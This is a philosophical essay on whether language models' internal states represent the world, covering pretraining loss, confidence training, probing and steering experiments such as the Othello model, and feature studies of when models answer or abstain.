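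An invented example shows how this differs from scoring forecasts of the facts. Suppose that after a question about Australia's capital, 60% of texts continue with "Canberra", which is correct, and 40% with "Sydney". Treat each name as one token, and assume that nothing earlier in the text indicates which will follow. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.60, its average penalty is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.60 - 0.4 \ln 0.40 \approx 0.67$$

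The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The table compares this figure with others and includes the penalty the model would incur if every text gave the right answer.

| Probability of "Canberra" | Average penalty on the actual texts | Penalty if every text were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.05 |

A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 is much closer to the truth than one that gives it 0.60, but its penalty is nearly twice as high. By pretraining's standard, the 0.95 model is overconfident.

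The same preference for 0.60 appears in the individual steps of training. Each text pushes a token's logit up or down, in proportion to the difference between the token's probability and what happened (1 if the token came next, 0 if it didn't). At 0.95, a text with "Canberra" pushes that token's logit up by 0.05 units, and a text with "Sydney" pushes it down by 0.95. The average push is

$$0.6 \times 0.05 - 0.4 \times 0.95 = -0.35$$

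so the probability falls. At 0.60 the pushes cancel out. The actual location of Australia's parliament affects this calculation only through what people wrote.

### Text as the standard of correctness

In *Are language models rational?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists argue that a merely pretrained model has no beliefs, because its states don't have the standard of correctness that beliefs have. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but other states can represent something false without being defective. For example, someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake.

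Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states so that its probabilities match the training text. By that standard, whether a state is working properly or defective depends on whether it contributes to the right probabilities. Because this standard doesn't involve truth, Hofweber and colleagues conclude that none of these states is a belief.

They think this holds even if the model has built a world model, an internal representation of the things and people the text is about. An inaccurate world model might be simpler than an accurate one and still predict the text well. For instance, a world model in which the Sun goes round the Earth would be false, but it could predict most sentences about sunrise and so do what it was supposed to do.

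This argument seems to prove too much if it is about representation in general. If a state's usefulness for some further end ruled out truth as a standard, no animal's perceptions could be mistaken. Natural selection preserved the frog's visual system because it helped frogs reproduce, and a false perception that helped them reproduce would have served just as well. Yet the main theories of natural function still allow the frog's states to be false.

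Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, because their argument is only about belief. They grant for the sake of argument that a model's states represent the world, and they describe the inaccurate world model as false. So even if a pretrained model has no beliefs, it could have false representations of the world. Whether it does depends on what training selected those states to do.

### Tracking the world in order to predict text

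Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is a kind of selection and can give a model's weights functions. Weights that reduce the penalty tend to persist, like traits that increase an animal's fitness. Mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm changes each weight in the direction that lowers the penalty. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because either process provides a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

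A closer comparison may be with the pigeon that learned to peck when a green light was on, since training changes one network many times rather than breeding from a population of networks. If a connection in the network lowers the penalty because it passes on information about some condition, the algorithm strengthens it, much as grain strengthened the connection between the pigeon's visual state and its pecking.

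The condition could be a fact about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that pretraining does not directly reward a model for representing the truth. (In their 2024 version they said this of training as a whole. In the version published in 2026 they note that post-training adds other rewards.) But they argue that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. For example, a model would predict the words of a physics textbook better if it represented some of the physics.

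An extension of the Canberra example shows how this might work. Suppose half the texts are encyclopaedia articles, 95% of which have "Canberra", and half are casual posts, 25% of which do. The overall share is still 60%. A model that can't tell the two kinds of text apart has an average penalty of 0.67 nats. A model that can, and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 in articles and 0.25 in posts, has an average penalty of 0.38 nats.

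The model could memorise both figures for each of the thousands of such questions, but it might be more efficient to store the correct answers once, store the common mistakes once, and estimate how well informed each writer is. A state that stores a correct answer would have lowered the penalty because it matched the facts. On most theories of natural function, that would make it a good candidate for having the function of indicating a fact.

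Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a theorem about when such distinctions lower the penalty. The theorem compares encodings of the state of the world, each of which distinguishes some possible states and merges others. The lowest penalty an encoding allows is the unavoidable entropy of the text plus an excess, which is zero if and only if the encoding merges only states that lead to the same predictions in the training text.

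Suppose a diary entry is equally likely to come from a wet or a dry day, and its next word is either "umbrella" or "hat". Diarists write "umbrella" 90% of the time on wet days and 10% on dry days. If a model uses earlier evidence of the weather to tell the days apart, its average penalty can be as low as 0.33 nats. If it treats all days alike, the lowest it can get is 0.69 nats. But if diarists wrote "umbrella" equally often on wet and dry days, telling the days apart would not lower the penalty.

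Dalla Riva also trained very small models on code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many nested brackets. He then compared how well they predicted properly bracketed code and the same code with its brackets shuffled. A model trained on code without brackets predicted both about equally well. When a tenth of the training code had brackets, the model's penalty was 0.46 lower on the proper code than on the shuffled code, and when all of it did, 0.78 lower. The models were never given labels for which code was balanced, so next-token prediction alone made them sensitive to a structural property of the code.

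These results concern which distinctions a model keeps, but they don't settle what its states represent. The fuel gauge with rotated labels also keeps every distinction between fuel levels, even though it is always wrong. Dalla Riva says the theory is not about honesty, calibration or any richer kind of understanding.

Dalla Riva also disagrees with Goldstein and Levinstein about where selection happens. He compares the training of a single model to an organism's development, and compares evolution only to the way developers copy, modify or abandon whole models. In an experiment with a population of small models competing on the bracket test, the average share of bracketed code in their training rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. If developers similarly keep the models that do best on factual tests, the truth could affect which models survive even before post-training. But he thinks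 the conditions for this kind of evolution are more plausible in controlled experiments than in the commercial market.

Even if pretraining gives some internal states the function of tracking facts, this function doesn't carry over to the model's output. The output probability has the function of matching the text, and a state that tracks the facts helps it do so. In the extended example, a model that had correctly stored "Canberra" would still be doing what it was trained to do if it gave that word a probability of only 0.25 in a casual post.

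Base models are well calibrated on trivia, but this agreement between token probabilities and truth could be a by-product of matching text that is mostly true. Similarly, a doctor can tell how well a heart is pumping from the sound it makes, but the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make the sound.

### Two doubts about functions from pretraining

Some philosophers doubt that pretraining gives a model any function that concerns the world. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model could become very good at predicting the next token and at writing new text in the language, but its states wouldn't be about anything in the world. Since ordinary pretraining uses the same task, Grindrod concludes that it probably doesn't provide the kind of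 function that mental representation requires.

The example shows that the training procedure alone doesn't give a model functions that concern the world, but the procedure may still do so when the text is meaningful. Text in the artificial language doesn't depend on anything outside it, so no state could lower the penalty by tracking the world. Similarly, a pigeon whose grain arrived regardless of the light wouldn't learn to respond to the light, but that wouldn't show that pigeons can't acquire functions by learning.

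Grindrod also objects to the view that post-training determines whether a model's states represent anything. Pretraining produces most of a model's impressive abilities, so he finds it odd that a comparatively marginal procedure should decide this. His own proposal is that a model's outputs get their meaning from the existing language they belong to, which applies to the printed sentences but not to the model's internal states.

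A small amount of training can matter if it is of the right kind, however. In Dalla Riva's theory, post-training adds new tasks to the original ones, and the strength with which training separates two states of the world is a weighted average over both. Suppose that this strength is 0.01 in pretraining and 0.41 in post-training, and that a model ignores distinctions below 0.05. Post-training then needs only a tenth of the weight to make the model keep the distinction, since

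$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.41 = 0.05$$

How much a procedure improves performance is a poor guide to whether it changes a function. For example, a mechanic can give a fuel gauge a new function without altering the gauge.

The other doubt is about error. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the AI researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen discuss how to tell what a network's internal states represent. Petersen observes that when a language model prints that the Earth is flat, people call it a mistake because they compare the sentence with the facts. But a theory of natural representation needs a state that is wrong by the system's own standard, and by that standard a model that has predicted its text well has made no error.

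Petersen's point is correct for output probabilities that match the text. But a pretrained model can still be wrong by its own standard. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 where only 60% of texts have it, it has failed to do what pretraining selected it to do, whether or not anyone interprets the figure. This is an error about the text, though. As a probability that "Canberra" is the correct answer, 0.95 would be closer to the truth than 0.60.

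Wentworth suggests a teleosemantic approach, which looks at what training optimised an internal state to do and not just at what it correlates with. A reader commenting on John and Steve's dialogue instead proposes judging a state by the predictions it leads to. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark will expect to see a horse when they switch on a flashlight. Under this test, a state can be wrong without any history of selection. But a pretrained model predicts only text, so the test would reveal an error about Canberra only if the error made some text harder to predict.

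### "True" or "widely asserted"

Suppose researchers find an internal state that is active when a pretrained model processes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and thousands of other true statements, and inactive for most false ones. The state could represent that a statement is true, but it could equally represent that people widely assert it, because most of the true statements are widely asserted and most of the false ones are not.

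This is the disjunction problem again. The state may also be active for the false but widely repeated claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. That activation is an error if the state represents truth, but correct if it represents being widely asserted. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlations can't settle such questions in machine learning, just as they couldn't for brains. They propose looking at what a state does for the rest of the system and how it contributes to the system's success.

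For familiar claims, that approach seems to favour wide assertion. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are either true and widely asserted or false and not widely asserted, and the other 100 are popular errors. Wide assertion helps predict how people talk about all 1,000 claims, while truth is a good guide for only 900.

New claims support the interpretation that training gives model probabilities the function of indicating what is true, rather than what people write. Perhaps no one has ever written down the sum of 4,817 and 2,966, in which case the model can't rely on how often people say that it is 7,783. A state that carries the correct result helps predict what a careful writer will put after the equals sign. But a defender of the textual interpretation can reply that the state represents what a competent writer would assert, which is the same number.

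Some text depends more directly on facts than on opinions. A traveller who goes to Sydney to visit the national parliament will write about not finding it, however many people believe it is there. An astronaut's account of looking for the Great Wall can likewise contradict the popular claim that it is visible from space. A state that tracks the facts would help a model predict such reports, whereas one that tracks popular opinion would mislead it. But Dalla Riva's theorem implies that no amount of pretraining can reward a model for distinguishing two possible worlds in which people would write exactly the same things.

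The theories of natural function then divide much as they did over the frog. Neander said that the frog's state represents an object and not light because responding to light was a means of responding to objects. In pretraining, by contrast, tracking the world is a means of predicting text, so her rule gives less support to contents about the world. Shea's theory gives more support, because it allows the outcome that training stabilises to differ from the content. The outcome could be successful prediction of text, while the correlation that explains this success is with a fact.

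Some researchers hope to avoid this dispute by comparing models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, large models with different designs and training data develop similar internal structures because they all approximate one reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity between models doesn't show what their states represent, because two models trained on the same popular errors would also resemble each other. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who later found that much of the reported similarity disappeared after correcting for chance correlations, which become more common as models grow.

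### Raters, cameras and selected texts

Post-training can reward true answers more directly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that this gives some models functions that concern the world. It distinguishes a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so. When human raters judge answers partly by truthfulness, the model gets the ultimate function of producing true statements. If it later produces a false one, it fails at that function and misrepresents the world.

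Their theory also requires the model's states to carry information about what they represent. Text provides this information indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a language model is another link in this chain of communication. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, says the problem of connecting a model's states to the world remains unsolved, but agrees that the relevant connection is a direct one.

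Hofweber and colleagues also think that post-training for truthfulness can turn a model's states into beliefs. But they raise the worry that raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

Suppose raters share a misconception about 100 of 1,000 questions and know the answers to the rest. A model that always gives the true answer wins their approval 900 times, while one that gives whatever they believe wins it 1,000 times. Training would favour the second model, so its history gives it the function of matching the raters' beliefs. If the raters look up the answers to 80 of the 100 questions, the truthful model wins approval 980 times, and the model that still repeats the misconception wins it 920 times. With these numbers, the truthful model wins approval more often once raters look up more than half of the answers they would otherwise get wrong.

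The worry is serious, but it applies more to some kinds of post-training than to others, depending on whether the truth can change the reward when it conflicts with the rater's first opinion. Developers who tell raters to reward truth give the model the assigned function of being truthful. But the model has a natural function of being truthful only if the truth itself affected which answers earned the reward.

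Hofweber and colleagues suggest that perception, such as images from a camera, could also give a model's states truth as their standard. They acknowledge a similar worry, that a camera may connect the model only to how things appear. However, perception has an advantage over an unchecked rater because later events can correct it. A traveller who walks towards a mirage finds no water, whereas a model that repeats a rater's mistake is still rewarded.

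Training a model on images as well as text isn't enough to give it a function concerning the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, and find nothing in its training that would give it such a function. The images, like the text, are data to fit, so if a photograph of a wolf has the caption "a husky", training rewards CLIP for matching the two.

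The last proposal in *Are language models rational?* is to pretrain a model on text that people have chosen for its truth. It isn't enough for the text to be true by luck. Removing every text that says "Sydney" would make the ideal probability for "Canberra" 1, but the algorithm would make the same changes to the weights if those texts had gone missing by accident. If the editors' purpose matters, it does so either by assigning a function or because the truth explains why the remaining texts were there to learn from.

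Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more speculatively, that a prompt with several worked examples, such as colour names with their numerical codes, may give a model a temporary function of getting further codes right. They also suggest that a model trained on records of a board game may acquire the function of predicting legal moves, because learning the rules is the best way to predict the records. This second suggestion avoids the problem of popular errors if all the recorded moves are legal, but then it can't establish whether the model's function is to predict legal moves or moves likely to appear in a record.

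### Scoring a model's stated confidence

Engineers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether the model says it is 50% or 100% sure, so this reward doesn't train the model to report its confidence accurately.

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

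$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when q equals p. The table works this out for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct.

| Stated confidence | Average reward for correctness alone | Average reward with the confidence penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
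| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the confidence penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. With both parts, the highest average reward an answer can get is p², where p is its chance of being correct. That is 0.49 for a 70% chance and 0.09 for a 30% chance, so the model still does best by giving the most probable answer.

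A logarithmic penalty of the kind used in pretraining would not guarantee this. For an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, the average reward would be at most 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would get a higher reward, zero, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues found that their method greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of questions the training didn't include. Training on correctness alone made calibration worse.

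This training distinguishes true answers from widely asserted ones as well as the answer key does. If the model gives a popular wrong answer with 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.81, however many people would agree with the answer. There is therefore more reason to think that the model's stated confidence has a function concerning the facts than that a token probability does. More exactly, the function of the stated confidence is to match how often such answers are correct.

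Training may strengthen the link between some internal state and the stated probability because that state indicates whether the answer is correct. If so, the resulting function is natural in Dretske's sense rather than merely assigned, even though engineers chose the reward for their own purposes. On his account, the pigeon's state also acquired a natural function, even though an experimenter decided when the pigeon would get grain.

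The assigned and natural functions of a model's probabilities can differ. Suppose the answer key used in training wrongly lists Sydney as Australia's capital. The engineers meant the probability to track truth, so high confidence in "Sydney" is a mistake according to its assigned function. But training rewarded high confidence in "Sydney", so the probability may be fulfilling its natural function. The two functions agree when the key is correct.

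Engineers could also reverse the scale by rewarding the model for printing "30%" beside answers that are correct 70% of the time. Training would then give "30%" the natural function of indicating a 70% success rate, although it would still mean 30% in English. The gauge with rotated labels has the same conflict between function and printed meaning.

Temperature scaling is a harder case for the view that optimisation is enough for a natural function. Its goal and measure of success is the best fit to known answers, but no internal state comes to control the output because of what it indicates. If optimisation were enough, a barometer maker who turned a screw until the dial matched the weather records would also give the barometer a natural function.

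Confidence training can do more than temperature scaling because it changes the weights, which can bring new internal states into use. But we can't tell from the reward which states the model now uses. If long questions in the training set are usually harder, a model could get much of the reward by stating lower confidence on long questions.

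## Checking whether an internal state is used and can be wrong

When a driver presses the accelerator in an older car, a cable pulls the throttle open. The cable's position carries information about the pedal and makes the engine speed up. But it would be odd to say that the cable represents the pedal's position, because a mechanic can explain everything the cable does by saying that it pulls the throttle open.

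William Ramsey objects that many supposed representations are like this cable. They respond to one thing and cause another, which isn't enough to represent anything. The objection applies especially to neural networks, because machine-learning researchers often call any state between a network's input and output a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's complaint that the representational theory of mind is becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which Ramsey calls "utterly vacuous".

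Tests of use are meant to answer this objection. Researchers leave the model's input alone, change an internal state, and check whether the output changes in a way that fits the state's supposed content. A state that merely correlates with something fails, because changing it doesn't affect the output. A state can also fail by affecting the output in a way that doesn't fit its supposed content. In Yetman's example, someone uses a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk, and the map's information about the streets plays no part.

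The throttle cable may pass even this test. If a mechanic pulls it halfway by hand, the engine behaves as though the pedal were halfway down. Passing the test therefore shows that the system uses a state, and that the state doesn't merely correlate with something, but it doesn't show that the state is more than a relay.

### Removing, changing and correcting a state

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns three widely accepted conditions on representation into experiments. To represent a property, a state must carry information about it, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as a complete definition.

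Suppose the property is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. After "The man with the children", a model should give "is" a much higher probability than "are", even though the nearest noun is plural. At each layer, the model turns the sentence into a list of numbers called an activation. To test whether a layer's activations carry information about the property, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "singular" or "plural" from them. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry that information. A low enough average error guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between the activations and the property.

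Nobody knows how the model's later layers decode an activation, so Harding uses probes as proxies for them. The probes should be small and usually linear (they only weight and add up the activation's numbers), because a very powerful probe might extract something that the later layers can't. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt in which one clever player can follow clues that nobody else can. A simple probe's failure is also weak evidence, because the later layers may be able to extract what the probe can't.

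To test use, the researcher alters the activation so that the probes become less certain. If g is a probe, h the activation and a the alteration, the condition is

$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

where H is the entropy of the probe's prediction. A prediction of 95% singular has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and a prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit. The condition must hold for every successful probe that is a plausible proxy, since the later layers might otherwise still read the information in another way. Meanwhile, probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. Without this control, the researcher might scramble the model's information about the sentence's structure and wrongly conclude that the model was using number.

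The output must also get worse in the expected way. If the model gave "is" 99% and "are" 1%, a change to 50% each is evidence that it uses number. A change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" might also make the prediction worse, but the verb would still be singular. Harding adds that removing information about number shouldn't affect sentences where number is irrelevant. If it does, the alteration has probably damaged something else.

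To test for misrepresentation, the researcher starts with the model's mistakes. In Harding's example, BERT, an older language model, judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because one of its states misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until the probes' predictions are closer to the truth, again leaving other properties unchanged. If a probe's probability for "noun" rises from 10% to 80%, its divergence from the truth falls from 3.32 bits to 0.32. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to "grammatical", that supports the explanation that the state misrepresented the word.

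The table applies the three tests to the singular and plural example.

| Condition | What the researcher does | Result for representation | Result against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Trains probes to predict number | A simple probe succeeds on new sentences | Many different probes fail |
| Use | Removes the information about number | "Is" and "are" become about equally probable | The verb doesn't change, or only its tense does |
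| Misrepresentation | Shifts the state to "singular" where the model wrongly chose "are" | "Is" becomes more probable than "are" | "Are" stays ahead |

The negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones, because removing one copy of the information may change nothing if the model has a backup. Yetman compares this to a house that catches fire from burning grease and lightning at the same moment, where preventing only one would not have saved it.

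Researchers can't check every other property that altering an internal state might disturb. They can compare the alteration with random ones of the same size and look for sentences that have one of two properties but not the other. Harding accepts that if they can't change one property without changing the other, there may be no fact about which of the two the state represents.

More basically, Millière and Buckner point out that correction experiments can't by themselves distinguish a representation, which can be wrong, from a mere causal mediator. If a throttle cable snags, the engine idles even though the driver is pressing the pedal, and freeing the cable fixes the problem. We can explain this without saying that the cable misrepresented the pedal. To call a faulty state an error, a researcher needs a standard of correctness, which usually comes from a theory of the state's function.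 Harding takes the standard from a task that the researcher stipulates, so her verdicts are relative to that task.

Once there is a standard, the test helps locate the error. Suppose the subject is singular and the model prints a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural", the state itself is probably wrong, and shifting it to "singular" should fix the verb. If the probe reads "singular", the state is probably right and a later step went wrong, as when a driver misreads an accurate fuel gauge. It would also help to check a second output that depends on grammatical number, such as whether the model continues with "he" or "they", because an alteration that only made the word "is" more probable would fix the verb but not the pronoun.

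### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

Yetman leaves misrepresentation off the list. On Yetman's account, a system's internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold:

- Information: the state carries information about the feature.
- Exploitability: the system can use that information.
- Behaviour: using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- Role: the state plays a causal role in the mechanisms behind that behaviour.

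The conditions are jointly sufficient, and Yetman takes no position on whether each is necessary. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. The last two conditions keep the account from counting everything as a representation. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but its user does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

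Harding wants correct representations to explain a system's successes and misrepresentations to explain its failures. Yetman replies that a representation explains neither without the procedure that uses it. A driver with an accurate map will reliably get lost if they read it with the compass reversed, while one whose map is right only about the highways will do well on the highways. Yetman also notes that knowledge is a representational state, yet nobody can know something false.

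Harding has good answers to these objections. Her criterion requires only that a state could be wrong, and she says that errors usually, not always, harm performance. The highway example even supports her, because a map can be wrong about the side streets only if it is the kind of thing that can be wrong. A person who knows that it is raining has a belief that would have been false, and so not knowledge, in dry weather.

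Leaving out the possibility of error also makes it harder to answer Ramsey. The throttle cable carries information about the pedal that the car can exploit, and it is part of the mechanism by which the car responds reliably to the pedal in all sorts of weather. Yetman could say that this behaviour is too simple to be robust, but also says that robustness has no fixed limits and depends on the task and the environment. Requiring the possibility of error would exclude the cable, provided that its function is to pull the throttle and not to indicate the pedal's position.

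### The board inside an Othello model

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player has to keep track of these changes to know which moves are legal.

In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on millions of transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts listed only moves, such as "E6", with nothing about the rules or the board. Yetman reports that up to 99.99% of the model's moves were legal. When Li and colleagues retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal. A table of memorised games would have lacked many of these positions.

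But good play alone doesn't establish that the model has an internal board. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who finds her way to her children's school from an unfamiliar place. She might have a map, but she might also have tried every street, or she might always turn right when she's lost, which happens to work in her town.

Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations, and succeeded only with nonlinear ones. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also worked if the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". When they added a vector to the activations to switch one square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that this is strong evidence that the model uses the internal state,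 because the transcript stayed the same and so only the internal state could account for the new moves.

The choice of labels matters. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probes on the activations with a baseline that used only where the players had placed their discs and ignored colour changes.

| Labels | Linear probe on the activations | Baseline without colour changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white, empty | 74.5% | about 76% |
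| Mine, theirs, empty | 98.6% | about 80% |

The first probe's accuracy of 74.5% with three possible labels is not good evidence that the activations carry the state of the board, because someone could do as well by noting just where discs were placed. Only the second probe recovers information that requires following the discs' colour changes.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports another experiment, which addresses the worry about backup copies. A linear probe read the squares with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed the directions that the probe relied on, a newly trained probe reached only 33%, which is chance. The network apparently had no second copy that a linear probe could read. This result doesn't show whether the model's moves got worse.

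*MetaOthello* (2026) tested steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, on models trained on more than one version of Othello. Directions from a probe for classic Othello changed the model's board state in a variant called DelFlank almost as well as DelFlank's own directions did, even though the two sets were only moderately similar. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction overlaps with something the model uses, but the direction may not match it exactly.

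There is a good case that a switched square is a misrepresentation. Training rewarded the prediction of moves in legal games, and tracking the board helped because the board determines which moves are legal. The usual dispute about whether a state represents the text or the world matters less here, because the transcript completely determines the board. Even if the state only summarises past moves, it summarises them wrongly after the switch.

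The researchers caused this error themselves, but it is still an error, just as a fuel gauge still gives a wrong reading if a vandal has bent its needle. An error the model made without intervention would reveal more about why it fails. A researcher could collect the model's rare illegal moves, look for a misread square in each position, and correct it. If the illegal move then became improbable, the misread square would explain the move. If the probe had read the board correctly, the fault would lie in a later step.

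The probe's mistakes would complicate this test. At 99.4% accuracy, it gets about one square wrong every two or three positions, while the model makes an illegal move perhaps once in 10,000 moves. Most of these errors must therefore either come from the probe or have no effect on whether the model's move is legal.

It is also unclear how much of the board any one state represents. Millière and Buckner cite research suggesting that the model uses a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than one consistent procedure for working out the board. Yetman notes that late in a game the model often computes its next move before it has computed the board, because almost every empty square is legal by then. The model could then represent a square incorrectly without making a bad move.

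### Familiar names and invented answers

Researchers have found states in full-sized language models, which they call features, that seem to represent particular things. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to both pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in several languages. They concede that responding to the bridge doesn't make the feature a representation, since any good predictor will contain variables that correlate with whatever produced its data. But the feature also affects what the model writes. When researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote that it was itself the bridge.

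Beckmann and Queloz add that if training gave the feature the function of representing the bridge, its activation by anything else is an error. But the steered case is a poor test of this. Setting a feature to ten times its maximum is like forcing a needle past the end of its dial, and we can learn little from it about errors in normal use.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced an error that Claude 3.5 Haiku made without being steered, while studying why it answers some questions and declines others. If someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model doesn't recognise the name, so it apologises and says it can't tell. If the name is Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball".

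The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when the model is talking with a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The model therefore declines by default, and a familiar name makes it more likely to answer.

Steering supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the same features for Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain responses such as "Hypothetical". But the account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

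The natural error occurred when someone asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked about a less well-known researcher. For Karpathy, several known-answer and familiar-name features were weakly active. When the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. This intervention comes close to Harding's correction test, and the output improved as expected.

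Whether the features misrepresented anything depends on their content. If they represent that the name is familiar, they were right, because Karpathy's name is familiar, and the mistake was in the connection that lets a familiar name suppress a refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact. If they represent that the model can answer the question, they were wrong.

Theories of natural function disagree here much as they did about the frog. On Neander's theory, the features' content depends on what they respond to, which seems to be familiarity. On Millikan's, it depends on the circuit they control. Letting the model answer was useful in training when it had the answer, so on her theory the features represent that the model has the answer, and they were wrong in Karpathy's case. A researcher could get evidence for one reading over the other by asking the model both easy and obscure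 questions about the same famous people. If the features' activity depended only on the name, the familiarity reading would explain it better.

Separate steering experiments have also made a chat model invent answers about unknown names and decline questions about known ones. In these experiments, the direction for unknown names weakened the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a person. This makes error harder to define. Suppose the state mistakenly becomes active for a familiar name and blocks retrieval of the answer. The content "this name is unfamiliar" would be false, but the content "the model can't answer" would be true because the state blocked retrieval.

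### Confidence and the choice to abstain

A familiar name is only a rough sign that an answer will be right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for a state that indicates correctness more directly. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and recorded the temperature-scaled probability each model gave its chosen answer. Then they asked the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

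GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It abstained more often when the probability of its first answer had been low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%. This probability predicted abstention much better than the question's general difficulty, its wording, or how closely Wikipedia articles matched it.

Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B to test for a causal role because they could change its activations. They selected 25 questions for which the best answer was far more probable than abstaining and 25 for which the two probabilities were close. The model had answered all 50 correctly. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering vector, which they added to or subtracted from the activations on 500 other questions.

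| Steering | Questions on which the model abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

An internal state clearly affects abstention in the direction that Kumaran and colleagues predicted, but it is less clear that the state is confidence. They built the vector from the gap between the best answer and abstaining, so it may just make abstaining, the fifth option, less attractive, whether or not the answer seems correct.

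Their analysis of the mechanism doesn't remove this doubt. They attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in that gap, and 26% to a change in how confidence leads to abstention. But the program always picked the most probable option, so the model abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. A shift in the gap is therefore almost the same thing as the change in behaviour it is supposed to explain. A vector from questions without a fifth option would be better evidence, especially if it also affected other behaviour, such as whether the model hedges or looks something up.

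In another experiment, which bears more directly on Ramsey's objection, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and the probability of their first answer still strongly influenced whether they abstained. The effect of a given level of confidence thus depended on an instruction, unlike the effect of a throttle cable, which is the same whatever the driver says. The models didn't follow the instruction exactly. For example, when GPT-4o's first answer had a probability of 80%, it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The experiment also measured output probabilities, so it shows flexible use of an internal state only if those probabilities reflect one.

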